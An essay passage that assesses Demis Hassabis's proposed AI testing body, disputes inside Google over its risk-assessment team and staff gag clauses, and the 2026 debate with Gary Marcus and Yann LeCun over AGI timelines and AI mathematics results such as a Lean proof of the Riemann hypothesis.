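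A body that the big labs pay for could be too soft on them or too hard on their smaller rivals. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Hassabis anticipated some of this criticism by exempting weaker models, reserving board seats for open-source developers and letting any company qualify as a frontier lab. But the existing frontier labs would help write the first tests, so they could favor methods that suit their own models or that only a rich company can afford.

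Military models are a bigger gap in the plan. As Kahn points out, a government could build a powerful model for its own forces without selling it in the United States, so it would not need the body's approval. Such a model could still cause a catastrophe. Hassabis hopes that the American scheme will lead to shared international standards, but he doesn't say how they would bind armies. A regulator for commercial products could not solve this problem, so it would be unfair to reject the plan for that reason alone, but the plan covers only part of the danger Hassabis describes.

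### What came of the plan

Hassabis told Axios in July that setting up the body should take "months" and that he hoped to see it working "before year-end". He had already briefed the Trump administration and found the response "very positive". Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

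Two months later OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. There was still no consensus on how to proceed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meanwhile, Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The body does not appear to have started work by early December 2026, so Hassabis will probably miss his target.

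The three companies can set up the voluntary stage by themselves, but only the government can make the tests compulsory. Without its help, the result would resemble the Seoul commitments with a better testing laboratory. That would still be an improvement, because outside experts would see some models before the public did, but a company in a hurry could ignore the new rules as easily as the Seoul commitments.

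### Two disputes inside Google

In late August 2026, a few weeks after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, news came out that Google was moving a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles public policy and government relations. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models, according to *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

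Separating the people who assess a model from those racing to finish it has some merit. But the global affairs team has its own reasons to want favorable results, since its job includes lobbying. Assessors also need to see a model early and talk to the engineers who built it. Whether the move did harm depends on whether they can still do this, and on whether anyone has to listen when they object to a release.

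The other dispute concerns what staff may say in public. Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, and colleagues in Britain then checked their contracts for a clause banning criticism of the company for life, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post report, quotes one employee who thought that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people".

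Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports Google's reply that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new hires' contracts. The old contracts still contain it. Former staff do speak out about AI in general. In September Bilal Chughtai, who had worked at DeepMind, wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". It takes more courage to say that a former employer skipped a test or ignored a warning, and the public may have no other way to find out. Researchers who signed the old contracts must rely on Google's assurance that they can speak freely. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it from those contracts too.

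## Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and the dispute over timelines and hype

Hassabis and his safety critics agree that AGI could arrive soon. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, and Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, have disputed this for years. Marcus and LeCun disagree about what current AI systems lack, and Hassabis has agreed with each of them on some points.

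### Marcus on rules and structure

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal connections until its outputs match its training examples. Marcus has argued since the 1990s that this makes a network good at cases that resemble the examples and unreliable elsewhere. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he then gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong because it had learned that the last digit is always 0. A person would have seen that the rule was to repeat the input.

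Marcus concludes that intelligence needs some built-in structure and a capacity for symbolic reasoning, which means applying explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. He doubts that larger neural networks will develop this by themselves. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and favor combining networks with symbolic methods.

In 2018 Marcus applied the argument to DeepMind in the paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games, as starting from a blank slate. Marcus replied that its designers had given it the rules of Go, a network layout suited to a board, and a hand-written procedure for searching through possible moves. He was right about the design, but DeepMind's main point still held because none of these parts specified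 which moves were good. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, also had to learn how its games worked by playing them, though it kept the search procedure.

Marcus has liked some of DeepMind's work for the same reason. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he pointed to two DeepMind mathematics systems that combined neural networks with symbolic software. He also predicted that generative AI like ChatGPT "will soon flame out", though he didn't expect it to disappear completely.

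### LeCun on the physical world

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs. At Davos two months later, he argued that large language models had succeeded because "language is easy", according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). The models could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no household robots, and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere. LeCun thinks the models lack a "world model", which would let a system predict what will happen next and what its own actions will cause, as people do when they plan. AMI Labs hopes to train world models on video to predict what objects will do rather than every pixel.

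LeCun still proposes a neural network that learns from data, so he and Marcus could not both be right about what to build next. LeCun also has a company that depends on his being right.

LeCun supports his view with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text about a word long. At three bytes each, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes by sight, as much as the largest models have by reading. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

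But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child sees nearly the same thing from one second to the next, whereas people write text to condense what they know. Children born blind also learn to reason normally. LeCun's conclusion covers only text, while Gemini and its rivals also learn from images. He is right that language leaves out a great deal, and at least one researcher at Google DeepMind agrees. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy wrote that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need simulated worlds in which to develop physical intuition.

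### Whether anyone can forecast AGI

In April 2025 DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, published a 145-page paper on AGI safety. They were "highly uncertain" about timing but found it "plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2030. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, had a more basic objection, that the concept of AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically" (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). A Google spokesperson replied that the paper's safety measures could apply under more than one definition, and that its argument did not depend on a strict one.

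That is a good defense of the safety measures, because a company can guard against a system that helps people make weapons without deciding whether to call it AGI. But it doesn't justify the predicted date, since two people can both predict AGI by 2030 and mean very different machines.

This complaint applies less to Hassabis than to most, because his definition of AGI requires every cognitive ability that people have. But nobody has a complete list of those abilities. He also rarely gives a probability for his predicted dates, so if AGI arrived two years late, it would be hard to say that he was wrong.

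### Hassabis's changing forecast

Hassabis gave his most specific date in May 2026, when he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*). The table shows how his forecasts changed over the year.

| Date | Forecast | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | "five to 10 years" | 2031 to 2036 | Kahn |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
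| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| June 2026 | three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| July 2026 | "probably only a few short years away" | no years given | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

The middle of Hassabis's range moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029 in nine months. Over a longer period the trend is less clear. In January 2025 he told an interviewer that AGI was "probably three to five years away", which meant 2028 to 2030, and two months later he told NBC News five to ten years. He was already talking of "just a few years" in May 2023, though only as a possibility (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). Some of the movement is probably due to imprecise answers in interviews. Kanchwala also found that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis had forecast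 earlier in 2026.

There are reasons to suspect Hassabis of hype. He works for a company whose value depends partly on what investors expect from AI. He also admitted to Axios that some of his language, such as "foothills of the singularity", was "a little bit provocative", because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. If he chooses words for their effect, even for a public purpose, he may choose his predicted dates for AGI the same way.

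Hassabis's worst lapse came in 2025, when he told WIRED that AGI should bring an age in which people "colonize the galaxy", and that this would begin in 2030. Wilkins mocked the remark in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025). Hassabis may have meant only that the age of abundance would begin then. Even so, he was treating the earliest date in his range as the expected one, since he was giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years.

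On the other hand, Hassabis has usually been more cautious than his competitors. At the same Davos meeting where Hassabis said five to ten years, Dario Amodei said that AI would be doing Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Someone who only wanted attention or investment would not have spent 2025 giving later dates than his rivals. Hassabis also had real developments to respond to in 2026. In May he said that AI agents were starting to work and that he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path. AI systems then solved a series of famous mathematical problems.

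The direction of the change therefore seems justified, but he hasn't explained its size. In January he thought that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and he listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Reasoning has clearly improved since then, but he hasn't said which breakthrough provided the other abilities, and researchers have worked on some of these problems for decades. 澎湃新闻 links his October forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, but the company's drug-design system is too specialized to be more than weak evidence about AGI. The company says the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases.

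His views on regulation also fit awkwardly with the new date. He told The Wall Street Journal in the same October interview that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and that lawmakers should wait until people understood the technology better, but there is not much time to wait if AGI is two years away.

### Hassabis as a skeptic

Hassabis has also attacked hype. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he said it was "nonsense" for competitors to call their models "PhD intelligences" (Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*). He said the models had some abilities at that level, but a general intelligence would have to perform that well in all areas. He added that the models could not keep learning after training, a problem he told Kantrowitz "has not been cracked yet" (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*).

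A month after the summit, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck announced that two researchers had used GPT-5 to solve ten Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Hassabis called the announcement "embarrassing". In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus listed this rebuke among the signs that hopes of reaching AGI through language models had "fallen apart".

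Marcus cited Hassabis again on 25 May 2026, sharing his remark that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve". Marcus used it against Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, in *This creates problems for the @Kevinroose narrative that AGI is near* (Marcus, 2026). But Hassabis told Axios the same month that AGI might be three or four years away. He agrees with Marcus that existing systems fall well short, and Marcus can fairly quote him on that, but they disagree about how quickly developers can close the gap.

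Hassabis risks little by criticizing OpenAI. His Einstein test, which asks a model to derive general relativity from what people knew by about 1911, is better evidence that he is serious, because Google's models have to pass it too. The cutoff is meant to separate discovery from recall, since every modern model has been trained on text about relativity. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the model would have to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

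A model trained on text up to 1911 would start with one of Einstein's main clues to general relativity, because he had already published the insight that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. A failure would be hard to interpret, since much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, and the model might lack data rather than creativity. A success would be far more informative, provided no later physics had slipped into the training data.

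Legg, who helped to popularize the term AGI, has changed his forecast less than Hassabis and has long given 2028 as his median. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang agreed that AGI had arrived. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Legg called this premature and thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%.

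Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, so it need not match Einstein. Hassabis now expects his much more demanding kind of AGI at most about a year later, which makes him the bolder of the two. Both men are directors of the DeepMind Institute, which Google launched that month to publish essays on AGI. In its opening essay, the directors wrote that systems still failed at some basic tasks but "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

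### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, seven months after the dispute over Bubeck's claim, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of other results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many consider the most important problem in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede recount these events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

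Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was about 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution in 2035, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

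Marcus did not dismiss these results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's October release "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers. He rightly complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its method or failure rate, so nobody outside the company could tell which.

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and its library mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep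 Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was spectacular but led to little outside chess.

The comparison is weak. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and documents. Lean can confirm that an argument is valid, but somebody or something still has to come up with it. Marcus also complained about the proof's length, and Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, which these proofs do not. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it does not diminish the model's achievement.

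Marcus's arguments about human guidance and checking are stronger. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. A neural network succeeded by working with a symbolic checker, which also fits his view that the two belong together. That success is much harder to reconcile with his older claim that networks fail outside their training data, because no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

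Another test, ARC-AGI-3, bears on that claim more directly. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Developers can train on similar puzzles, so the gain may be narrower than it looks, but it does show that the March scores were not proof of a fundamental limit.

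LeCun's position has held up better, partly because he now states it more carefully. In 2023 he argued that language models were doomed because they produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 pieces would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But this argument assumed that a model could not notice its mistakes and go back. Models can do this, especially with a checker to help, as a valid proof of 76,000 lines shows.

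In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). He said the real world was much less predictable. A teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The mathematics results don't rebut this point, but they do count against his remark at Davos that he could not imagine building agents without world models. Agents now do useful work on computers, so either they have learned to predict the consequences of their actions there, or they don't need to.

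Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accuses skeptics of a "shell game" in which they dismiss each new achievement as never having been the one that mattered. Hassabis is not guilty of this, since he said in 2025, before AI had solved any Millennium Prize problem, that solving one would not satisfy him. Marcus has a mixed record. AGI was not imminent when he declared "game over" in October 2025, at least by Hassabis's definition, but language models did not fail. Much of his case now concerns money. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that models cost too much to train and run, that they are still unreliable, and that profits remain elusive, but all of this could be true of a technology close to AGI.

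The dispute now depends largely on how far AI's success in mathematics will extend to other fields. Marcus thinks it will stay mostly in fields where answers are easy to check. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Researchers can often measure whether a change makes a model better, so the methods may work on AI research even if Marcus is right about their limits.
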